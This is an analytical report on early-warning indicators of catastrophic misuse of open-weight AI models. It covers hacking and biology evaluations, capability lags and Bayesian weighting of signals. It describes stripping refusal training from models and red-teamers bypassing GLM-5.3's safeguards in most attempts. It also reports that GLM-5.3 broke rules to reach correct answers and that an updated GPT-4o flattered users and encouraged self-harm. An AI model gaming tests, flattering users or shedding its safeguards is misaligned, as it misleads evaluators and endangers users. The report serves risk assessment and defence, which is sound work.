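# Leading indicators that misuse of open AI models is moving toward catastrophic scale

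## What counts as an early warning of catastrophic misuse

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run, alter and copy the models. Researchers and companies like them because they can adapt the models freely and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Criminals also use them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The larger fear is that open-weight models will one day help someone kill a great many people or wreck systems on which a whole society depends.

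An early warning would be a public sign that misuse is moving toward catastrophic scale while there is still time to act. Governments need such signs because they face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Open-weight models make this dilemma harder because nobody can take them back once they are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats their misuse as a shared international concern for that reason.

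### What a developer can and cannot see

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so the release is not fully open source. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to change it.

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can log exchanges, block them, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then returned to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

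When someone runs a downloaded model on private hardware, no provider handles the request or keeps a log of it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers therefore cannot watch how people use the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source. The admission carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, is a Chinese developer of open-weight models. That leaves indirect evidence, such as abuse on comparable closed services, altered copies on public hosting sites, and incident reports that organisations choose to share. The largest models are a partial exception because they need so much hardware that some users will have to rent it, and the rental company may hold records that the developer does not.

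Developers of both open and closed models train them to refuse harmful requests. Closed services usually also filter what users send and what the model returns. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without such filters and can alter the model to remove its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes removing refusals as quick and cheap. Thousands of these uncensored models already exist. Users can sometimes trick closed models into answering too, but the provider then has a chance to notice and fix the fault.

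How dangerous a model's answer to a harmful request is depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model beyond what other available sources would give. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook. Concern about mass harm centres mainly on biology, chemistry and cyberattack, where a modest gain in ability could have very large effects.

### Where catastrophe begins

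An indicator of catastrophic misuse can be right or wrong only if "catastrophic" is defined. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines it with numerical thresholds. The bill is the first law in the United States on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm briefing Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight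 to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

The numbers in the law's definition apply well to open-weight misuse, but the rest of the definition does not. A gang that steered a model through an attack on a hospital network, approving each step, would seem to fall outside the cyberattack clause because a human was supervising. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later alterations by the developer, and an open-weight model below that threshold could still do harm. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

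For open-weight models, it makes sense to keep the two thresholds and the single-incident rule and drop the other conditions. Catastrophic scale then means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost, in one event to which a model materially contributed. These thresholds are a minimum, since conventional attacks without AI have passed the casualty figure many times and a pandemic would exceed it by many orders of magnitude. The single-incident rule also excludes harm spread across many events, such as a million small frauds that could together take well over $1 billion.

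The statute builds uplift into the law by excluding information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Bengio and colleagues describe a stricter comparison, marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from everything that already exists, including earlier models. By that measure, a new open-weight model that only matches last year's adds almost no risk. They also warn that small increases, each acceptable alone, can compound into a large one over successive releases. Anyone watching for early warnings therefore has to track the total risk as well as the amount added by the latest release.

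### From capability to harm

A model can contribute to a catastrophe only if it can give useful help in a hazardous domain. Someone with a version that does not refuse must also want to cause harm and try to do so. Early attempts may fail or do limited damage. An attempt causes large-scale harm only if it also gets past obstacles outside the model, such as practical difficulty, police work, software patches and DNA order screening.

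Tse and colleagues similarly divide the problem into what the model's weights make possible, who might exploit them, the setting in which people run the model, and how well society can withstand the result. They consider a risk unacceptable when exposure from the model, its users and its setting exceeds society's resilience, so whether a given model is tolerable can vary by year and country. They pay particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, without which a given plot would fail. A model may improve at many other tasks without bringing anyone nearer to mass harm if it still lacks the capability that attackers need.

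The links affect one another. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four tiers, from ordinary users who modify nothing to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. A well-equipped team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for people without that skill to download. Within a day, a few people can therefore give everyone access to a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

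The public signals attach to different links:

| Link in the chain | What outsiders can watch | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests of hacking and biological ability; the capability lag between closed and open-weight models | Before harm, possibly long before |
| Access without refusals | The number, quality and spread of uncensored models | Before harm |
| Interested people | Discussion of AI among offenders and extremists | Before harm, if talk turns into action |
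| Attempts and small harms | AI in documented malware and intrusions; arrests and prosecutions | After the attempt, perhaps before something larger |
| Large harm | Deaths, injuries or losses above the threshold | Too late |

A leading indicator changes before the harm it warns of, early enough to act on, while a lagging indicator, such as a prosecution, appears only after the harm or the attempt. The same event can be both, depending on the harm in question. An arrest for an AI-assisted intrusion lags that intrusion but could be a leading indicator of a far worse one. That works only if small harms reliably come before large ones, which is doubtful where harms are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. A capable and patient attacker might also skip the small harms.

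Since the early Cold War, intelligence analysts have listed what an enemy would have to do before attacking and then watched for those steps. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this method to AI systems that escape their operators' control, and its central distinction between indicators and indications also applies to misuse. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. For example, "Criminals use an open-weight model to carry out an intrusion from start to finish" is an indicator, and a documented case would be an indication. Writing the list in advance helps keep analysts from deciding, after any alarming story, that it was the sign they had been expecting.

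Their scale of warning levels is harder to adopt. It runs from 0, where nothing has been observed, through findings confined to research and then isolated incidents, up to 5, where control has broken down and harm is widespread. Measurable harm first appears at level 4. That is late to become seriously worried about a release that can't be reversed, so a scale for open-weight misuse would need finer distinctions at the lower levels.

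### Three tests of a good indicator

Lead time is the interval between the signal and the harm, and its usefulness depends on how long a response takes. Six months is ample time to repair a piece of software but far too little to build vaccine factories. The available responses also narrow once a model's weights are published, because the developer can no longer delay or cancel the release and defenders can only make attacks harder or less damaging. The capability lag provides some lead time, since a closed model's abilities preview what open-weight models may do later. Bengio and colleagues put this lag at less than a year in February 2026. Developers can add lead time by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues recount that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, before wider access opened through a hosted service, and that the full weights came out only after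 safety evaluations were complete.

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a signal is. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the danger is growing, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not growing. A signal with a ratio of 1 is worthless, however alarming it looks. Rising scores on general tests have a ratio close to 1, since models improve every year whether or not anyone is planning an attack. Test results become more informative when the tester states which attacker the test is meant to represent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that evaluations routinely leave this implicit, and proposes fixing six attributes of the attacker beforehand, including prior knowledge of the field, money and time. The same score might be strong evidence of danger from a novice with a month to spare but no evidence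 of danger from a state weapons programme.

Low scores are weaker evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Low scores call for extra caution when a model's weights are open, because testing the released version gives only a lower bound on what the model could do after someone modifies it.

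Observability is the simplest of the tests, and the one that indicators of open-weight misuse fail most often. The requests that dangerous people make would be the most revealing evidence, but when a model runs on private hardware, only the user sees them. Abuse of closed services is the obvious substitute, but it may mislead, because the people careful enough to avoid a monitored service are the ones an analyst would most like to see. The tests also conflict with each other. Capability results are public and early, but they don't distinguish well between a growing danger and ordinary progress. A seized laptop containing a half-finished plan is much clearer evidence of danger, but it comes late and investigators may keep it secret.

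### How much one signal is worth

An analyst can use Bayes' theorem to update a prior belief when a signal appears. The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the analyst starts with a 1% probability that misuse of open-weight models is moving toward catastrophic scale. Suppose also that a certain signal appears 80% of the time if the danger is growing and 20% of the time if it is not. The signal's likelihood ratio is then 80/20, or 4.

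Picture 10,000 such situations. The danger is growing in 100 of them, and the signal appears in 80 of those. It is not growing in the other 9,900, and the signal appears in 1,980 of those anyway. An analyst who sees the signal is therefore in one of 2,060 situations, of which 80 are dangerous:

80 / (80 + 1,980) ≈ 3.9%

The signal nearly quadruples the probability, but about 96 in 100 alarms are still false because the starting probability is low. The same problem affects warnings of any rare danger.

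Further signals are easier to combine using odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and each independent signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. One signal with a ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 99, and a second of the same strength raises them to 16 to 99, which is a probability of 16/115, or about 13.9%. Four such signals would be needed to raise the probability above one half. Waiting for a probability that high would be a mistake if the harm is great and the precaution costs little, because a 13.9% chance of catastrophe can justify considerable spending.

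The absence of a signal is also evidence, but only if observers could have seen the signal. If they could have, the absence of the same signal gives a ratio of 20/80, and the 1% falls to about 0.25%. If nobody could have seen it, its absence is equally likely either way and the probability stays at 1%. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far should not be taken as evidence of safety. That is a little too strong as a blanket statement, since a catastrophe is hard to miss and its absence is evidence against the most alarming estimates of present danger. It is much weaker evidence about hidden preparations or models more capable than today's.

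Ratios can be multiplied only if the signals are independent of one another both when the danger is growing and when it is not. Real signals often share a cause. Suppose a developer releases a strong new open-weight model. Test scores jump, uncensored copies multiply within days, and criminal forums discuss it heavily. An analyst who treats these as three independent signals, each with a ratio of 4, would raise the probability that the danger is growing from 1% to about 39%. But the release alone could produce all three, with no change in anyone's willingness or ability to do mass harm.

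The right ratio for a second signal is the one that holds given that the first has already appeared. If the shared cause makes the second certain to follow the first whether or not the danger is growing, that ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 3.9%. If instead the second signal follows the first 90% of the time when the danger is growing and 60% of the time when it is not, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to about 5.7%. That is well short of 13.9%, even though the second signal alone could be as strong as the first. The same applies to news reports. Five articles about one piece of malware are a single observation, while a laboratory test and an unrelated police seizure are much closer to two.

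## Tests of hacking ability in open models

Laboratory tests of hacking ability are among the earliest signals. A tester gives the model access to a computer system with known weaknesses and records how far the model gets toward a fixed goal. Testers can run the same exercise on open-weight and closed models to measure how far the open ones lag behind.

### How AISI measures the lag

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models could manage apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025. All of these leading models were closed. In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

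The estimate is based mainly on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task and may use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. AISI averages the model's success rates, finds an earlier closed model with a comparable score, and counts the months between the two releases.

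AISI also runs models through simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The one it reports in detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the short tasks, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model five months older. The lag was longer on the simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and stalled after about step 11. AISI therefore puts the lag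 at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could pay for about 70 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, although the weaker model might fail at the same point every time. AISI ran the open-weight models through providers other than the developers, and an attacker who rented hardware to avoid detection would also pay a different amount from the advertised prices.

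AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. When a run stalls, it also can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost its way in a long plan. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them, and that the results can't be used to judge other hazardous domains such as biology.

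### The joint test of Kimi K3

The next strong open-weight model arrived within weeks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, opened Kimi K3 to users through its own service on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, before anyone could download the model.

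K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. An average of 17 implies that the other nine runs ended at about step 15 on average, so the success was well outside K3's usual performance. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

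The other main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model is told about a flaw and earns points for each stage it reaches in turning that flaw into a working attack. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it in an average of 20. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The overall scores understate the difference because K3 earned all of its 32% on less serious stages.

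UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and supplies the initial access. This could help an extortion gang, but it is a long way from catastrophic scale.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers had switched off their outer safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. The comparison therefore shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get from them. A criminal with a normal account might get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that blocks the request.

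The assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They express that ability on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. K3's score has a wider margin of error than the scores of models tested on many benchmarks.

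### From August to December 2026

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on Z.AI's next model, cites K3's failure to run code on any ExploitBench task as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That conclusion was reasonable for K3, but GLM-5.3 had already weakened it for open-weight models in general.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, but remained weaker at the later stages of an attack. The GLM-5.2 score matches the official one, which is some reason to trust the GLM-5.3 score.

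Z.AI produced this improvement in two months without building a new base model, so an observer who watched only for new base models would have missed it. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of general data. As Z.AI did more post-training, the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected.

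Two official evaluations followed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's evaluation, published on September 17, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in an evaluation published on October 30, found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

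Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, so their own conclusions deserve more caution than the official ones. They liken GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks on software unaided. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier and offered it only to selected defenders. The team also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the method.

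Irregular, a security research firm that is neither a government body nor a competing developer, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed 3 of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Progress had been quick, since Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of this kind.

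Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the same approach Z.AI had taken. This time the developer tried to limit hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from the training data. K3 had scored 33% on a hacking test. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal cut K3.1 Pro's score on that test from 90.5% to 81%.

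Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points it had gained since K3. General programming skill probably explains much of what remained, since GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown along with its coding. Removing material has one advantage over refusal training, which leaves a model's knowledge intact. Someone who strips out K3.1 Pro's refusals still has a somewhat weaker hacking tool, unless they also retrain it on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

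*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the most recent survey of the gap between open-weight and closed models, covers general ability, not hacking. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by this measure. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

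| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

An open model's lag in general ability is a poor guide to its lag in hacking. K3, for example, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but it failed to run code on any of the tasks where the leading closed models succeeded about half the time.

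No fixed correction would convert open models' lag in general ability into their lag in hacking, because assessments differ on which is larger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on the hacking index of the research group Epoch AI, which puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

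The estimates may disagree partly because they measure the lag at different dates. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so K3.1 Pro's 64 days had become 93 by December 3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* in late October, compare GLM-5.3 with the closed models of 6 to 7 months before. If they were counting back from October, the lag when Z.AI released the weights in August was nearer to 4 or 5 months, which fits AISI's range. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train toward public questions, deliberately or not, so public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

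### Turning the lag into a warning window

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, but they cannot use all of it. Testers first have to establish what the closed model can do, and defenders then need time to act on the finding. What is left over is the warning window:

warning window = capability lag − time to evaluate − time for defenders to act

The window is positive if defenders finish before an open-weight model catches up. When it is negative, its size is how long they are exposed.

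CAISI's past evaluations show roughly how long testing takes. By CAISI's dates, its results on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, came out 36 days after the model's release in November 2025. CAISI (2026) took 22 days for GLM-5.2. The joint assessment of K3 took only seven days, though it covered fewer tests. All three models were open-weight, but testing a closed model should take similar work.

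As an example, suppose a new closed model shows that it can break into a type of old equipment used across a hospital group. The lag is about 120 days (4 months), the lower end of AISI's range. Evaluation takes 22 days, as it did for GLM-5.2. We assume the hospital group needs 180 days to buy and install replacements.

120 − 22 − 180 = −82 days

For nearly three months, anyone could download a model able to attack equipment that the hospitals were still replacing. Even with instant evaluation, the window would be −60 days, because replacing the equipment accounts for most of the delay. With a lag of 7 months, or about 210 days, the window would be just 8 days. Whether this hospital group is ready in time therefore depends on where the lag falls within AISI's estimated range.

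The example assumes that the hospitals start work when they learn about the closed model. If they wait until officials have tested a matching open-weight model, the lag doesn't help them, and the window becomes −202 days. Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3, or the four days between the K3 assessment and the promised release of K3's weights, would help only those who can respond within days.

Software makers can often respond much faster than hospitals. With a repair time of 14 days, the same lag and evaluation time leave a window of 84 days. But a repair protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs that the maker of the Firefox browser had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about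 $1,000 of computing. The time for defenders to act should therefore include the time it takes users to install the repair.

Defenders can gain time if a developer gives them early access to a closed model. Mythos Preview helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models were widely available, according to Fasano and colleagues. But the flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company analysis of the model, counts 2,436 flaws found with GLM-5.3, of which only 53 had been publicly disclosed by August 18. Some of the delay is deliberate, since finders usually give software makers time to prepare a fix, but a list that long will take a while to clear.

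### Where the tests mislead

The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. They have no defenders trying to throw the intruder out and no penalty for setting off alarms, and UK AISI and CAISI note that the designers built in a route from start to finish. K3 could fail nine times in the simulation and still succeed on the tenth, but a real company that noticed the first failure might close the way in before the second attempt. Real companies often miss intrusions, though, so the tests are probably a better guide to attacks on neglected systems than on well-guarded ones.

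Ten runs is also a very small sample. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. An attacker would need hundreds of attempts per success at the low end of that range and two or three at the high end. The difference between K3's one success and the leaders' six or seven is fairly convincing, but a difference of one or two successes would mean little.

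Other errors make models look weaker than they are. Criminals can get more out of a model than AISI tried to, and they can work alongside it. AISI's tests measure what a model does alone, so they do not directly measure uplift. A model that stalls at step 11 might still be useful to an intruder who knows how to get past that step. A skilled team, however, might gain little from a model that completes the whole attack.

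A high score can also reflect rule-breaking rather than hacking skill. Irregular found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as reaching right answers by breaking the rules. Testers have to read the records of successful runs before they trust the total. Simple counts of discovered flaws are also unreliable. According to noze, one benchmark's own research produced 759 program crashes, from which human reviewers confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

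The lag may change after a sudden advance in closed models. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, succeeding in two of ten runs. By late July, the best closed models succeeded in six or seven.

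In July, K3 could not match the April models at building attacks, but by the end of August GLM-5.3 had closed much of the gap. The lag seems to have stayed about the same through this jump in ability. That is a single case, and a future advance might depend on computing power or training methods that open-weight developers cannot quickly copy, which would lengthen the lag. The lag could also shorten without any public sign. Raschka notes that laboratories may have private models that reached the same scores earlier. An open-weight developer could release such a model at any time.

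Rising hacking scores, like rising scores on general tests, are weak evidence of a growing danger. It would be a much stronger warning if an open-weight model overcame an obstacle that has so far protected the most dangerous targets. One example would be reliably completing "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, with active defenders added. No model completed the simulation in AISI's spring 2026 tests, according to Digital Today. Industrial control systems run physical equipment, so a successful attack could injure people as well as cost money.

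## Tests and signs of biological misuse

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a practice network, but they can't let anyone practise building a biological weapon. They rely instead on written questions, plans that nobody carries out, and laboratory work with low-risk materials. Each of these substitutes leaves out part of what an attacker would have to do.

### What each kind of test can predict

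The quickest tests measure a model's knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, offers several, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it selects every true one and no false ones. Ten statements allow 1,024 selections, so guessing almost always fails. Human specialists provide the comparison, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

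A model may score low simply because it refused to answer. A high score shows that it can answer questions that specialists find hard, but an attacker would also need to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and do the physical work.

In planning tasks, people without specialist training write a plan, some with a model's help and some with only the internet. Specialists then grade the plans without knowing which are which. The difference in grades measures uplift, or how much the model improves the written plans. Nobody carries out the plans, so a persuasive plan may get a good grade even if it has a flaw that would make it fail.

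Randomized laboratory trials are the most realistic tests, but they give the least lead time. Researchers randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI, then check what each person produces. These trials are slow; the largest began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Because their capability lag is under a year, open-weight models may match the tested models by about the time the results appear.

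### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI became the first developer to publish a test of its own open-weight model after deliberately making it more dangerous, as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests, and trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They compared the altered models with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and for biology they also used three Chinese open-weight models as comparisons.

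On one biology test, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered version outscored human experts. The first result alone would have given a badly misleading picture of the model's ability. However, the altered version still trailed specialists at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model.

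The extra training in hacking raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving them below o3's. In the simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general ability, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Later open-weight models could therefore improve at hacking by getting better at long tasks. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network, though in a different simulation.

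OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss models stayed below the company's "High" level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, but its comparison with rival open-weight models probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead in dangerous capability, because the researchers altered only gpt-oss. The comparison also didn't show how dangerous the rivals could become after similar changes.

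The comparison with o3 also soon became dated, because OpenAI had already begun treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year in biology too, some should have reached a similar level by mid-2026.

### What open-weight models have reached since

An evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI supports that estimate. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which covered knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses.

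A broader comparison followed in November 2026, when the American developer Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam and 12 other open models on four of SecureBio's knowledge tests:

| Subject of the test | Questions | Expert reference score | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
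| Advanced biology problems | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |
| Virology (text-only questions) | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% |

The reference scores represent typical specialists, not the best ones. On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, the specialists answered only questions suited to their own fields, while the models had to answer every question. Three of the four tests have fixed answers, which left Reflection little room to favour its own model. On those three, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

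On the pathogen test, all 13 models beat the expert reference, and the top five were within one point of each other. The test therefore has little value left as a warning signal.

Models that anyone can download have probably overtaken the best closed models of early 2025 on questions like those in the Virology Capabilities Test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the original test, against 22.1% for virologists. At least six open models scored above 50% in Reflection's version, which used only the text questions from a newer edition. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but specialists scored almost the same on both versions.

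*ABC-Bench* (2026) introduced a set of tasks that require a model to carry out work on a computer, and AI agents matched or exceeded human experts on them. Reflection used two of these tasks. On the first, a DNA design task, 11 of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. The second tests whether a model can get around software for screening DNA orders, and the best average score was 46.2%. AI models graded the second task, and nobody placed a real order in either.

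Most of these models would answer many dangerous questions without being modified. *BioTIER* (2026) tests refusal with 398 high-risk requests that a model should turn down. Ten of the 13 models refused at most 35.9% of them. Any substantive answer counts as a failure to refuse, even if it is wrong or incomplete, so the results overstate how much useful help an attacker would get.

### Planning with a model's help

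Early planning experiments found little uplift. The research organisation RAND compared teams planning a biological attack with and without models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference (recounted in Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). OpenAI's study of 100 people using GPT-4 found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance, according to Chan and colleagues.

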